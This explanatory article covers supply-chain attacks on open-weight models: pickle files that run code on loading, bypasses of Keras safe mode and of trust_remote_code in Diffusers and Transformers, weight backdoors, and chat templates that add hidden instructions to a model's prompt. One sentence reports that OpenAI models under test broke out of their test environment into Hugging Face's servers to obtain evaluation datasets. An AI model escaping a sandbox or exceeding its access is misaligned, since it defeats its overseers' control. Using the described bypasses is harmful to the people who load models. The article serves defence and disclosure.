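# Supply-chain attacks on open-weight models, and how security advisories cover them

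## What a downloaded model contains and who can tamper with it

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, called weights, are public, so anyone can download and run it. Most people get these models from a model hub, a public site where developers share them. The largest is Hugging Face, which hosts models much as GitHub hosts source code. In a supply-chain attack on a model, the attacker alters something that the victim will download and trust, and the attack takes effect when the victim loads it. Security advisories, published notices that warn users about software flaws, were developed for programs with maintainers and version numbers. How well they work for models depends a good deal on which files a model includes.

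Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 3,192,960 models in late October 2026, compared with the "more than 2 million" public models that Hugging Face (2026) reported for 2025. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026), Hugging Face gained about 2 million repositories in the first ten months of 2026, which works out to about 6,600 a day. That figure presumably includes datasets and demonstration apps as well as models. Any member can publish a model, and anyone can download most models without an account, as the French technology site Clubic noted in *Hugging Face : les cyberattaques pourraient menacer les IA open source*.

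### From a name to a working model

To run a text model with Transformers, Hugging Face's Python library, a developer writes one line that calls `from_pretrained()` with the model's name. The name has the form `account/model`, where `account` owns the model, and it points to a model repository, which is one model's folder on the hub. According to Hugging Face's *Loading models*, the call downloads the weights and the configuration and loads them. The library function that does this is the loader.

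The loader first reads the configuration, a small text file that gives the type of network, the number of layers and their sizes. The "Auto" classes in Transformers use this file to pick the matching architecture, as The Coatless Professor's *Transformers Cheatsheet* explains, so the developer doesn't need to know the architecture in advance. The loader then sets up the network, fetches the weights and copies them in. If the repository offers weights as safetensors, a format that holds only numbers and a short header, the loader uses those. Older repositories may have only pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, which can run code when the file is loaded.

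The network still cannot read text, so a second call with the same name fetches the tokenizer, which cuts text into numbered pieces. The tokenizer comes with a chat template, a short piece of code that joins the system instructions, the user's messages and the model's earlier replies into the single string that the network expects. The model can hold a conversation only once both are loaded.

Hugging Face publishes most of the libraries in this chain, including Transformers, Safetensors, Tokenizers and PEFT, which is used for adapters (small sets of extra weights that change a base model's behaviour). A repository rarely holds every part in the table below, and file names vary.

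| Part | Usual file | What it supplies | What reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | `config.json` | Network type and dimensions | Transformers |
| Weights | `model.safetensors`, or `pytorch_model.bin` in pickle | The trained numbers | Safetensors; PyTorch for pickle |
| Tokenizer | `tokenizer.json` | The mapping between text and numbered pieces | Tokenizers |
| Chat template | `chat_template.jinja`, or an entry in `tokenizer_config.json` | The layout of a conversation | Transformers, through the Jinja template engine |
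| Python code | Files ending in `.py` | Architectures that the library lacks | The Python interpreter, if the user allows it |
| Adapter | `adapter_config.json` and `adapter_model.safetensors` | Extra weights for a base model | PEFT |
| GGUF model | One file ending in `.gguf` | Compressed weights, settings, tokenizer and chat template together | llama.cpp and programs built on it |

Model developers include the Python files because new architectures often appear before Transformers has the code to run them. The loader runs these files only if the user turns on `trust_remote_code`, which is off by default, according to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*. An adapter's configuration file names the base model it needs, so loading the adapter usually triggers a second download from another repository, which may have a different owner.

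Many models are not loaded with Transformers. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *PICKLEBALL* that an engineer usually trains and saves a model with some library, and whoever downloads it must load it with the same library, which the model's documentation identifies. Their examples are ultralytics for images, PyAnnote for audio and flair for text. The publisher of a model therefore also influences what software the downloader installs, and the choice of library gets much less attention than the choice of model.

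A download can also include files the loader doesn't need. The function `snapshot_download()` fetches every file in a repository unless the user filters them. Hugging Face's *Download files from the Hub* gives the example of a user who wants only the safetensors weights and skips files ending in `.bin`. Such a filter is useful in practice because developers who convert a model to safetensors often leave the old pickle file beside the new one, as Kellas and colleagues observe.

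### Commits, and what a bare name means

Hugging Face explains in its introduction to the hub that every model repository there is a Git repository, a folder that keeps its own history. Each upload creates a commit, a snapshot of all the files with a 40-character identifier that Git computes from the contents and the history. In practice, nobody can alter a file without changing the identifier. A branch is a label that moves to the newest commit with each upload, and the default branch is `main`. A tag such as `v1.0` normally stays on the same commit, but its owner can delete it and attach the same label to another one.

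The loader's `revision` setting decides which of these it follows, and the default is `main`, according to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*. If the user gives a model name without a commit, the loader therefore uses the newest version at that time. For each branch or tag it has used, the software on the user's machine keeps a text file containing the full commit identifier, which it updates to the latest commit on download, according to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*. If a model file has changed since the last run and the user asks for the latest version, the library downloads it and keeps the old one on disk, according to Hugging Face's *Manage huggingface_hub cache-system*.

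Loading the latest version of a model by default is convenient, but the model can change after a company approves it without anyone noticing. A company may test a model on Monday and use the same line of code on a new server on Friday, and the server will load any changes the owner uploaded in between. An attacker who takes over the owner's account does not have to persuade anyone to download the new commit, because existing scripts will do so automatically.

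A user can avoid this by passing the full commit identifier in place of the branch name. Hugging Face warns that the seven-character short form programmers commonly use with Git does not work. The identifier pins only one repository, so if that repository is an adapter whose configuration names a base model without a commit, the base model can still change.

### Derivative models and compressed copies

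Most people modify a released model before running it. They train it further on their own data (fine-tuning), average its weights with those of a related model (merging), add an adapter, or compress it. Most of these derivative models go back onto the hub under a new name and owner. 凤凰网, citing Hugging Face's autumn review (Reynolds 2026, *State of Open Source on Hugging Face*), reports that Alibaba's Qwen family alone has more than 170,000 derivatives.

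The `base_model` tag, a line of metadata that the uploader normally supplies, links a model back to the original. Researchers use these tags to work out which models were built from which. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of open-model adoption, draws on Hugging Face's record of which models serve as the base for fine-tuning. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) follows the tags to trace unsafe models up and down the chain. But a tag is only the uploader's statement and doesn't prove anything about the weights. An uploader can omit it or get it wrong, and Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier work that found that dependencies between models are often implicit and poorly tracked.

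Compression matters most for ordinary users because it determines which models fit on their machines. A model with 40 billion parameters needs about 80 gigabytes if each parameter takes two bytes, and about 20 if each takes four bits. The smaller version is usually packaged as GGUF, often by someone with no connection to the original developer. On Hugging Face's list of trending models in late October 2026, a 40-billion-parameter model called flint had a count of about 14,000, which apparently measured recent downloads. A GGUF copy from another account, Unsloth, had 178,000. Some originals are more popular than their copies: Qwen3.8-27B had 7.5 million, while a GGUF derivative had 1.7 million. These counts also track file requests, so they are a poor guide to the number of people. But for some models, most users seem to depend on an intermediary the developer did not choose.

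Such a user cannot check whether the copy is faithful by comparing its files with the original's, because compression changes nearly all the numbers whether or not anyone has tampered with the model. If the uploader has named the conversion tool and settings, the user could repeat the conversion and compare the results.

### Where an attacker can reach the download

The easiest place to tamper with a model is in the repository's own files. Anyone who can write to the repository, whether the owner or someone with the owner's stolen access token, can add a payload (harmful code or data) to any file that the loading software interprets. These files include pickle weights, Python code and chat templates, which give an attacker very different amounts of power. Kellas and colleagues describe payloads that researchers have found in pickle models on Hugging Face, including code that profiles the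 machine, steals credentials or opens a remote command line to the attacker. Such code runs while the model is loading, before anyone has prompted it.

An attacker can also change only the weights and leave every file well formed. A safetensors file cannot run code when it is loaded, but the format does not restrict how the model behaves afterwards. Kellas and colleagues judge a format's security by the range of operations it permits, which is a sound test for code execution but not for whether the weights produce a well-behaved model.

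An attacker can exploit a model's name without touching the genuine model. They can register an account or repository with a name similar to a popular one's and wait for users to mistype or search carelessly, or they can take over a name that its owner has given up but other people's code still refers to.

An attacker could also tamper with a model on the hub that hosts it. Clubic's *Après l'attaque par des agents IA* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI models under test broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's infrastructure to get evaluation datasets held on the servers. Clubic also reported that intruders at Fireworks, a company that runs and trains open models for customers, had viewed some customers' unfinished weights. In both accounts the intruders were reading data. Poisoning a download would have required write access, which is a separate permission, though a breach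 that gives read access can lead to write access. Many companies fetch models through an internal mirror, and whoever controls the mirror can change the models that staff receive.

Finally, the software that loads the model has its own supply chain. Transformers, PyTorch and the packages they depend on normally come from Python's public package index, not the model hub. If an attacker compromises one of these packages, malicious code can run even if the model itself is clean. Checking the model or choosing a safer weight format would not prevent this.

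### Vulnerability, malware and backdoor

These attacks exploit or produce three kinds of problem, each of which needs a different response. One is a vulnerability, which is a mistake in a product whose makers meant no harm. For example, a loader might have a setting meant to restrict it to reading numbers, but a malformed file could bypass that restriction. The fault is in the loader, so its maintainers can fix it and release a new version, and users can upgrade.

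Malware is software built to do harm. A repository whose weight file steals passwords works as its author intended, so there will be no corrected version. The hub removes the repository, and anyone who loaded the file has a compromised computer to clean up. Malware can also exploit a vulnerability. In the example of the malformed file, the file is malware and the loader is vulnerable, and reports about the two go to different people.

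A backdoor in a model's weights is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a particular phrase. It can't be traced to a faulty line of code, and ordinary tests miss it unless they happen to include the trigger. The owner can retrain or withdraw the model, but may struggle to show that retraining removed the backdoor.

Researchers do not always distinguish between these. Nguyen and colleagues use "vulnerable models" for all 16,977 models that appeared in a database of scan results from the security firm Protect AI as of January 2026. The group includes models whose files contain code that runs on loading, models with unsafe operations that run during use, and models with what they call backdoors, meaning hidden changes to the architecture. An attacker can write such a change into the network's structure without training the model. "Flagged model"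 is a safer term for the whole group, since it means only that a scanner has marked the model as unsafe or suspicious. Flags can be wrong, as when Hugging Face's scanner warned about a popular language model for the flair library. Kellas and colleagues examined the model's operations and the library's source code by hand and concluded that the model was harmless.

Warnings about ordinary software rely on identifiers, severity scores and advisories. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) ID is the public identifier of one disclosed vulnerability, made up of a year and a serial number. Authorised organisations assign the IDs under their own rules. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10, and scores of 9 and above count as critical. An assessor derives the score from questions such as whether the attacker can attack over a network, whether the victim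 has to do something first, and how much damage follows. The score does not measure how likely anyone is to exploit the flaw. A security advisory tells users what is vulnerable or malicious, which versions are affected, and what to do. It can exist without a CVE ID. An advisory for a library can simply tell users to upgrade past a certain release. That is harder for a model, because its repository often has only commits and no release numbers, and other people publish compressed copies under their own names.

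## Model files that run code when they are loaded

Almost all the malicious models researchers have found on Hugging Face use pickle, according to Kellas and colleagues. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding a Python object, and the instructions can include function calls, so these attacks do not depend on a bug. Security researchers have warned about this publicly since 2011.

### How a pickle file calls a function

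When a program loads a pickle file, a small interpreter inside Python runs the file's instructions in order. It keeps intermediate results on a stack, adding and removing items at the top. Most instructions add a number, text or a list to the stack. Some import a Python function or class by name. The REDUCE instruction takes a function and its arguments off the stack, calls the function and puts the result back.

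The harmless file below produces the number 4 without containing it.

| Instruction | What the interpreter does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Import `math.sqrt` | Finds Python's square-root function | the function |
| Push 16 | Adds the number | the function, 16 |
| Make a tuple | Wraps 16 as a list of arguments | the function, (16) |
| REDUCE | Calls the function on 16 | 4.0 |
| STOP | Hands the top item to the program | empty |

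When a program loads a model file to read its data, Python may also call a function that the file's author chose. For example, the file can make Python call the square-root function on 16. If the author replaces that function with one that runs operating-system commands, and replaces 16 with a command, then opening the file runs that command with the user's permissions.

An attacker can also add such a call to somebody else's model. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, 2024) tested this on copies of popular models by inserting a call that wrote a short text file to disk. It worked in 8,190 of the 8,604 pickle-based files tested, and most failures came from missing libraries. The genuine model still loads after the inserted call runs, so the victim may notice nothing.

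Pickle cannot drop support for function calls, because legitimate models use them. A model's weights are tensors, which are grids of numbers, and pickle has no built-in instruction for making one. A PyTorch file therefore contains the name of a PyTorch function that rebuilds a tensor, along with the arguments to pass to it. Library developers use a method called `__reduce__` to specify which function and arguments pickle records when it saves an object. Most models need only a few such functions, but pickle allows a file to call almost any function on the user's machine.

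### What other formats can execute

Pickle is often hidden inside other formats. PyTorch's usual save function produces a ZIP archive with a pickle file inside, and the formats joblib and dill extend pickle. The extensions for these files include `.bin`, `.pt`, `.pth` and `.pkl`.

| Format | What it holds | What can execute | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle, including most PyTorch files | Instructions for rebuilding objects, and numbers | Almost any Python function, unless the loader restricts it | On loading |
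| Keras (`.keras` and the older HDF5) | A description of the layers, and weights | Python code in some layers, unless the loader blocks it | On loading or in use |
| TensorFlow SavedModel | A graph of operations, and weights | The operations, some of which can reach files or the network | Mainly in use |
| ONNX | A graph built from a limited set of operators, and weights | The operators, plus any extension library the user adds | In use |
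| GGUF | Weights, settings, tokenizer and chat template | Only the chat template | When a program lays out a conversation |
| safetensors | A header and numbers | Nothing | Never |

The security documentation for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning framework, warns that models are programs. A SavedModel can do harm without Python code, because some of TensorFlow's ordinary operations can be misused. Nabeel and Starov (2025), in *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs*, searched the source code of TensorFlow 2.18.0 for operations that stay in a saved model and can read or write files or use the network. They found several whose stated purpose was something else, such as debugging.

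These operations run when the model is in use. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) tested attacks from earlier research in which a TensorFlow model sends a private key to a remote server, or gives an attacker a way to log in, when the victim asks it for a prediction. Someone who only loads a model in an isolated environment before moving it to a production server would miss these attacks. So far the danger seems mostly theoretical. Kellas and colleagues knew of no real-world attacks that abused operations in SavedModel or ONNX files.

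ONNX is a format for moving models between frameworks. Casey and colleagues class it as unsafe because they could store Python code as text in a model's metadata. But that code runs only if the victim's own script extracts and executes it, and any file that allows comments could carry code in the same way. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, judge that ONNX's limited set of operators makes arbitrary code execution unlikely, which seems more accurate.

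The first eight bytes of a safetensors file give the length of the header, the header lists the tensors, and the rest of the file is numbers. The format has no way to name a function for the loader to call. A malformed safetensors or GGUF file could still exploit a bug in the program that reads it.

### PyTorch's restricted loading mode

PyTorch's developers kept pickle but limited what a file can call. Version 1.13 added a `weights_only` setting to `torch.load`, the function that reads PyTorch files. When it is on, PyTorch uses its own restricted interpreter, which can rebuild tensors and basic Python types but blocks any function outside a short approved list. The setting was off by default until PyTorch 2.6.

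Some harmless models fail to load in this mode. Kellas and colleagues were able to analyse 1,426 of the 1,500 most popular repositories that offered only pickle files. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one model used a function that was not on the approved list, often from a major library such as NumPy or Transformers. Users can add functions to the list, but they have to work out for themselves which are safe. Some libraries avoid the problem by turning the restriction off. The text library flair does this in its loading code, so its users get unrestricted pickle even with a recent version of PyTorch.

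The restricted mode has also had flaws. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes one that let a file run code even with `weights_only` turned on. It affected PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, and the developers fixed it in 2.6.0, which also made the mode the default. The discoverer, whose report appears in OSV's *PyTorch*, points out that PyTorch's documentation had described the mode as safe. The flaw mattered most to people who had turned the mode on as recommended, because anyone who had left it off was already exposed to ordinary pickle attacks.

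A second flaw became public in January 2026. According to OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026), the restricted interpreter would try to add dictionary entries to objects that were not dictionaries. It also failed to check that the stated size of a block of numbers matched the data in the file. A crafted file could therefore corrupt the program's memory and potentially run code. The approved list did not stop the attack because it did not need a forbidden function.

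PyTorch 2.10.0 fixed this, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1856*, but fixes take time to reach users. In June 2026, *CVE-2026-24747*, a page in the security tracker for the Linux distribution Debian, still listed the PyTorch packages in two Debian releases as vulnerable. One of those packages was version 2.6.0, which has the safer default and the 2025 fix but not the 2026 fix.

### Keras and its safe mode

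Keras is a neural network library that works closely with TensorFlow. Its current format, `.keras`, is a ZIP archive containing a JSON file that describes the model's layers. JSON cannot run code, but Keras creates the Python objects named in the file. A Lambda layer can wrap any Python function, and the file can include that function in compiled form. Keras 2.13 introduced `safe_mode`, a setting that is on by default and blocks such functions from loading.

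Digregorio and colleagues read through the loading code and found several ways around it:

- **CVE-2025-1550:** The JSON file could name an ordinary Python function as if it were a layer, and Keras would call it during loading. Keras 3.9 fixed this by restricting imports to a list of trusted modules.
- **CVE-2025-9906:** A Lambda layer could still refer to functions inside Keras itself, including one that turned safe mode off. A related route, which a researcher at the security firm JFrog found independently, let a model download files and became CVE-2025-8747. The developers tightened the checks and blocked several internal functions.
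- **CVE-2025-9905:** Keras ignored `safe_mode=True` without warning when the user loaded an older HDF5 file. Version 3.11.3 extended the protection to those files.

Google's security team initially declined to fix the HDF5 problem, telling the researchers that it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary" because the mode was not reliable enough. The Keras developers accepted the report when the researchers took it to them directly.

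More flaws followed in 2026. *CVE-2026-1462 Detail*, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes a layer in Keras 3.13.0 that loads a separate TensorFlow SavedModel. Safe mode did not stop the layer from loading an attacker's model. The attacker's code then ran when the victim used the model to make predictions. OSV's *Keras has an untrusted deserialization vulnerability* lists 3.13.2 as the fixed version.

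MITRE's official CVE record, *Deserialization of Untrusted Data in keras-team/keras* (July 2026), reported that Keras 3.14.0 treated an unset `safe_mode` as if the user had turned it off. This affects programs that copy a model or rebuild its layers directly, because those operations leave `safe_mode` unset. The security company Checkmarx's page on the flaw, *Deserialization of Untrusted Data*, lists versions before 3.15.0 as affected.

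Digregorio and colleagues argue that the risk comes from how much a format can express, whether it uses JSON or pickle. They found similar flaws in Skops, a format for models made with the library scikit-learn. Skops requires the user to approve any unfamiliar types before it loads a file, but an attacker could make it show the user one name and run something else. Version 0.12.0 fixed this. The argument seems right, given how often Keras developers have had to fix another way for a model file to run code. It also suggests that more such flaws will turn up as long as a Keras file can describe arbitrary layers.

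Users may put too much trust in the name "safe mode". The same researchers showed short loading scripts to 53 people who had shared or loaded models, and asked how comfortable they would be running them. Average comfort was 4.5 out of 10 with `safe_mode` off and 7.8 with it on, and the number of people worried about arbitrary code fell from 44 to 8. For `weights_only`, the average rose less, from 5.9 to 7.0. The researchers recruited participants through social media and personal contacts, so the exact numbers may not hold for other users.

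Many people also run versions that lack the fixes. After Keras 3.9 came out, several releases from 2023 still had more downloads than most of the newer ones.

### How common pickle still is

The best figures come from Kellas and colleagues, who surveyed Hugging Face ten times over about two years. They counted only repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and identified formats by file extension. In March 2025, 44.9% of these repositories contained a pickle model and 21% had no other format. The pickle-only group included 29 of the 100 most downloaded repositories, and more than 500 of its models came from Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel. The share may well have fallen since.

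Repositories with pickle files had more than 2.1 billion downloads a month. That total overstates the exposure because about 1.7 billion of the downloads were from repositories that also offered safetensors, which Transformers prefers. The 400 million or so downloads from pickle-only repositories are a better measure of how often people have no safer option.

Casey and colleagues reported a higher figure for March 2024, with 59% of 22,834 model files using an unsafe format. The two results are not comparable, because Casey and colleagues counted files and classed ONNX models and NumPy arrays as unsafe. If they had classed only pickle and its close relatives as unsafe, the figure would be about 38%. Their stated margin of error of 2% assumes a random sample, but they studied the 4,023 most downloaded repositories, so it does not apply to the hub as a whole.

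Few of these files are malicious. Casey and colleagues also loaded 12,973 model files, watched what each one did, and found 14 that were deliberately harmful or written to test an attack. Nine of them opened a remote connection to the victim's command line. The other five did things like open a web browser or list the files in a folder, and whoever wrote them was probably experimenting.

Developers still use pickle for several reasons. Safetensors, which Hugging Face released in September 2022, cannot store a model's architecture or the state of an unfinished training run, as Casey and colleagues note. Developers need that state to pause training and resume it later. Some libraries save and reload whole Python objects, so switching would mean rewriting how they load models. Kellas and colleagues add that PyTorch users are familiar with pickle and that converting between formats can cause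 compatibility problems. Somebody would also have to convert old models, whose original owners may no longer maintain them.

### What safetensors does not protect against

Safetensors does not detect altered weights, because a file in that format is valid whatever numbers it holds. The format also protects only the people who load it. If a repository still has the old pickle file, a script that specifies that file by name will load it, as will any library that does not support safetensors.

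A safetensors file does not include the model's architecture, so for most models the code for that comes from an installed library such as Transformers. For others it comes from Python files in the repository, which run if the user turns on `trust_remote_code`. In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) searched five model hubs for repositories with such code, using tags and file names. On Hugging Face they found 36,697 out of 2,107,935, or 1.74%. The share was 3.20% on OpenCSG and 4.65% on ModelScope. All 42 repositories on the two smallest hubs, OpenMMLab and PyTorch Hub, relied on custom code.

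The researchers then worked out which Python files could run during loading and checked them with several tools. One of these, Semgrep, which searches source code for risky patterns, flagged 1,691 of the Hugging Face repositories. On every hub, the most common weakness it reported was unsafe deserialization, which includes opening pickle files from untrusted sources. A flag does not prove that an attacker could exploit the code. A repository that offers its weights as safetensors can still include a script that loads a pickle file.

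## Code, configuration and chat templates shipped with the weights

Even when a model repository offers its weights only as safetensors, its Python files, configuration or chat template can run code on the computer that loads the model.

### How a configuration file leads to Python code

When Transformers does not yet support a model's architecture, developers write it as a class in a Python file and add an `auto_map` entry to `config.json` that names the file and the class. When a user calls `from_pretrained()`, the loader reads this entry, downloads the Python file and imports it. Importing the file runs its code with the user's permissions, including any commands unrelated to the model. The entry can also refer to a file in a different repository.

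Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio, works in much the same way. These models have several parts, such as one that processes the prompt and one that produces the pixels, and a Python object called a pipeline runs them in order. The configuration file, `model_index.json`, gives the pipeline's class in its `_class_name` field. According to Fluid Attacks' *Remote command execution In diffusers*, an entry in a vulnerability database, this field can point to a custom class in the repository instead of one from the library.

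`trust_remote_code` is meant to stop either library from running such files without the user's consent. If the setting is off and the model needs custom code, the loader should stop with an error that links to the file so the user can inspect it. Once the user turns the setting on, the code runs without further protection and has the same access as any other program the user starts. The setting does not cover pickle weights or chat templates.

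Refusing consent to run a model's custom code often means giving up the model, because Transformers generally cannot build the network without that code. The consent setting is therefore most useful for models that don't need custom code. For these, an unexpected request for consent is a warning sign, provided the loader reliably requests consent before running custom code.

### Three flaws in Diffusers

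In Diffusers it did not always ask. Zaban and Shani (2026), in *FaceHugger*, explain how a malicious repository could run code in versions before 0.38.0 even with `trust_remote_code` off. The two researchers, who work for the security company Zafran, traced what the library did after a user called `from_pretrained()`:

1. It requested the configuration file from the hub.
2. It checked whether the repository needed custom code, and stopped if the user had not allowed any.
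3. It sent a second request for the rest of the files.
4. It read the configuration again from the local disk, worked out which Python file to use and imported it.

The library checked for consent only in step 2, but the code ran in step 4. To exploit this, an attacker had to make custom code appear in step 4 that had not been visible in step 2.

CVE-2026-45804 let an attacker exploit the time between the two requests. If the user did not specify a commit, each request fetched the newest version of the repository. The repository's owner could serve a harmless configuration to the first request, then upload one that pointed to malicious code before the second. In Zaban and Shani's tests, the attacker had about 0.3 seconds to do this, and the attack worked only if the files were not already on the user's machine.

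An attacker could not time this for a particular victim, but the owner of a popular repository could switch the configuration back and forth until it caught someone. For example, a repository with 100,000 fresh downloads a day gets a little over one a second, so the attack would catch about one download for every three switches on average. Anyone whose first request arrived just after a switch would see the usual error, which might reveal the attack. The flaw has a CVSS score of 7.5, lower than the others, because the attack is hard to carry out.

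CVE-2026-44827 arose because two steps handled a missing value differently. A user can name a custom pipeline when loading a model, and if they don't, Python stores the missing value as `None`. The code in step 4 added `.py` to this value and looked for a file called `None.py`, which the check in step 2 never looked for. A repository containing `None.py` could therefore run code on every machine that loaded it, and the pipeline could still work normally afterwards. The attack required no particular timing and no change to the configuration file. The flaw scored 8.8.

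The third identifier, CVE-2026-44513, covers three related routes that another researcher reported. OSV's *Diffusers has a `trust_remote_code` bypass via `custom_pipeline` and local custom components* (2026) sets them out:

- **A pipeline from a second repository:** The user loaded a model from one repository and a custom pipeline from another. The library looked for custom code only in the first.
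- **A local model with a pipeline from the hub:** The user loaded a model from their own disk, so the library skipped the download function, which contained the check.
- **A local model with its own code:** The user loaded a saved copy whose configuration referred to Python files in the same folder. Again, the library skipped the check.

These also scored 8.8, but the first two seem less dangerous than `None.py` because the user had to name the attacker's repository as the pipeline's source. The third matters more to companies that download models once and then load them from an internal copy, since they might reasonably expect the setting to work the same way on a local folder.

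The race between the two requests was literally a gap between checking and loading. Zaban and Shani attribute all these flaws to that gap, but OSV better describes the others as the result of the developers putting the check in the download function instead of at the point where the library loads code. Version 0.38.0 moved the check to a function that every custom Python file must pass through, whether it comes from the hub or the local disk.

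Pinning a commit would have stopped the race, because both requests would have fetched the same files, but it would not have stopped `None.py`, which could already have been in the pinned commit.

Zaban and Shani reported the race and the `None.py` flaw to Hugging Face on 19 March 2026. Version 0.38.0 came out six weeks later, on 30 April according to the researchers or 1 May according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*. The CVE records for `None.py` and the three related routes followed on 14 May. GitLab's advisory on the race, *CVE-2026-45804* (2026), is dated 20 May, but the official CVE record appeared only on 15 July, according to the copy in GCVE's *Diffusers* (2026). A company that relied on official CVE records would have learned of the race eleven weeks after the fix. The researchers published their full account on 27 July.

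The status of the `None.py` flaw also differs between databases. GitLab's *CVE-2026-44827* (2026) marks the advisory as withdrawn, but Lutra Security's *Diffusers* (2026) lists the CVE record as published. GitLab's entry has the same title as the advisory for the three related routes, so someone may have taken it for a duplicate.

Attackers may never have used the race condition. In July, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded that a working demonstration existed, a lower category than active exploitation. In October, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, a statistical model, estimated a 0.37% chance of attacks in the next 30 days, according to GCVE.

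### Configuration flaws in Transformers

A more serious flaw in Transformers, CVE-2026-4372, let an attacker run code by adding one line to `config.json`. Pluto Security found the flaw and explains the attack in *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection*.

When Transformers loaded a model, it copied every field in the configuration file onto a Python object, including fields meant only for the library's internal use. One of these, `_attn_implementation_internal`, selected the code for attention, the calculation that relates each word to others in the text. Since version 4.50.0, Transformers could also download faster versions of such code, called kernels, from the hub. If the field contained a value in the form `owner/repository`, the library treated it as the address of a kernel, then downloaded and imported the Python package there without checking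 `trust_remote_code`.

The developers had anticipated part of the problem. Transformers removed the internal field when saving a configuration and replaced the public version when loading one, but it did not remove the internal field from a file that someone else had written. The malicious code could also be in a separate repository, so anyone inspecting the model's own files would find only safetensors weights and an unfamiliar line of JSON.

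The attack worked in versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, and only if the user had installed an optional package called `kernels`. Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of the vulnerable versions over 27 weeks, but the number of `kernels` downloads in that period, about 1.7 million, is a much better guide to how many installations were exposed. Pluto Security argues that the requirement concentrated the risk instead of reducing it, because machines with graphics processors are more likely to have the package and to hold valuable credentials. That is plausible for individual companies, but 232 million is still not a useful estimate of the number of exposed installations.

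Hugging Face fixed the flaw in version 5.3.0, released on 4 March 2026. The CVE record followed more than eleven weeks later, on 24 May, and Pluto Security published its findings on 4 June, according to SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026). Nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions were still being downloaded 7 to 8 million times a week, about 23% of the total. Pluto Security blames the low-key mention of the fix in the release notes, though many projects also delay major upgrades for fear of breaking something.

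The record also covers too many versions. MITRE's *Arbitrary Remote Code Execution via `_attn_implementation_internal` Config Injection in huggingface/transformers* (2026) lists every version before 5.3.0 as vulnerable, but Pluto Security found that the exploitable code first appeared in 4.56.0. A tool that matches installed versions against the record will raise false alarms on installations older than 4.56.0.

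Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-45946 · Hugging Face · Huggingface/Transformers* (2026) describes another problem with consent in Transformers, CVE-2026-5241, which affected LightGlue models in version 5.2.0. A model's configuration file could set its own value for `trust_remote_code`. The loader used that value when it loaded a second model inside the first, even if the user had set the option to `False`, so an attacker could in effect consent on the user's behalf.

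A milder flaw affected Transformers versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1. Some repositories include a Python file that changes how a model generates text, and Transformers saved this file to disk before asking for consent. If the user refused, the file did not run but stayed on disk. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, warns in *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) that a later, trusted load might pick up the file. CERT/CC contacted Hugging Face on 4 August and published the notice on 1 September under CVE-2026-80047. By then it had received no statement from Hugging Face and knew of no patch.

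Zaban and Shani also found a race condition in Transformers that affects users who have given consent. The library normally records the commit that the configuration came from and fetches the other files from the same commit, but in some cases it fetched the newest Python code instead. The owner of a trusted repository, or someone who had taken over the account, could briefly replace the code that users had reviewed. Transformers prints a warning when it downloads a new version of the code, but runs it anyway. Hugging Face has acknowledged the flaw. Zaban and Shani give no CVE ID for it.

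### How a chat template can change a model's instructions

Chat templates let an attacker influence a model without running code on the user's machine. Developers write these templates in Jinja, a language also commonly used to build web pages. The template turns a conversation into a single string by going through the messages in order, marking who wrote each one, and ending with the marker for the start of the model's reply. It can also add text, such as default instructions or a list of tools the model may use.

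Chat templates can contain conditions, which are useful when a model needs a different layout for tools or images. An attacker can use the same feature to add a hidden instruction. For example, if a company uses a model to answer questions about software, an altered template could check whether the user's message mentions installing a package and, if so, add an instruction to recommend the attacker's package. The user would see the question and answer but not the added instruction, because chat programs rarely display the full string sent to the model.

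Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time*, a study of templates in GGUF files, considers this kind of attack on an otherwise legitimate, working model. The attacker does not have to retrain anything, and comparing the weights with the original's would show no difference. In a repository with safetensors weights, the template is usually in a separate text file, so even the weight file is identical. A GGUF file contains both the template and the weights, so changing the template changes the file's checksum.

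The effect resembles a backdoor, since the behaviour can depend on a trigger. But a template is readable text, usually a few dozen or a few hundred lines, so a suspicious instruction in it is much easier to find than a backdoor in billions of weights. A user can also replace the template without changing the model. The attack fails if the program that runs the model uses its own template, or if the model does not follow the added instruction.

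A template can run code directly if the program that processes it doesn't restrict what it can do. Jinja's developers designed it for templates written by a website's owners, so its expressions can read the properties of Python objects and call their functions. A malicious template can use these to reach a function that runs operating-system commands. Jinja has a sandboxed mode that blocks this, and Transformers uses it. The Python package llama-cpp-python, which runs GGUF models, did not use it until version 0.2.72. This flaw, CVE-2024-34359, allowed a GGUF file's template to run commands on the user's machine when the program formatted a conversation, regardless of the model's reply.

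### The Malspark scan

In November 2026, a security project called Malspark found altered templates in five GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. Two of them also contained a hidden Windows program. The five repositories had been downloaded 2,428 times in total when Malspark published its findings on 27 November, according to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026).

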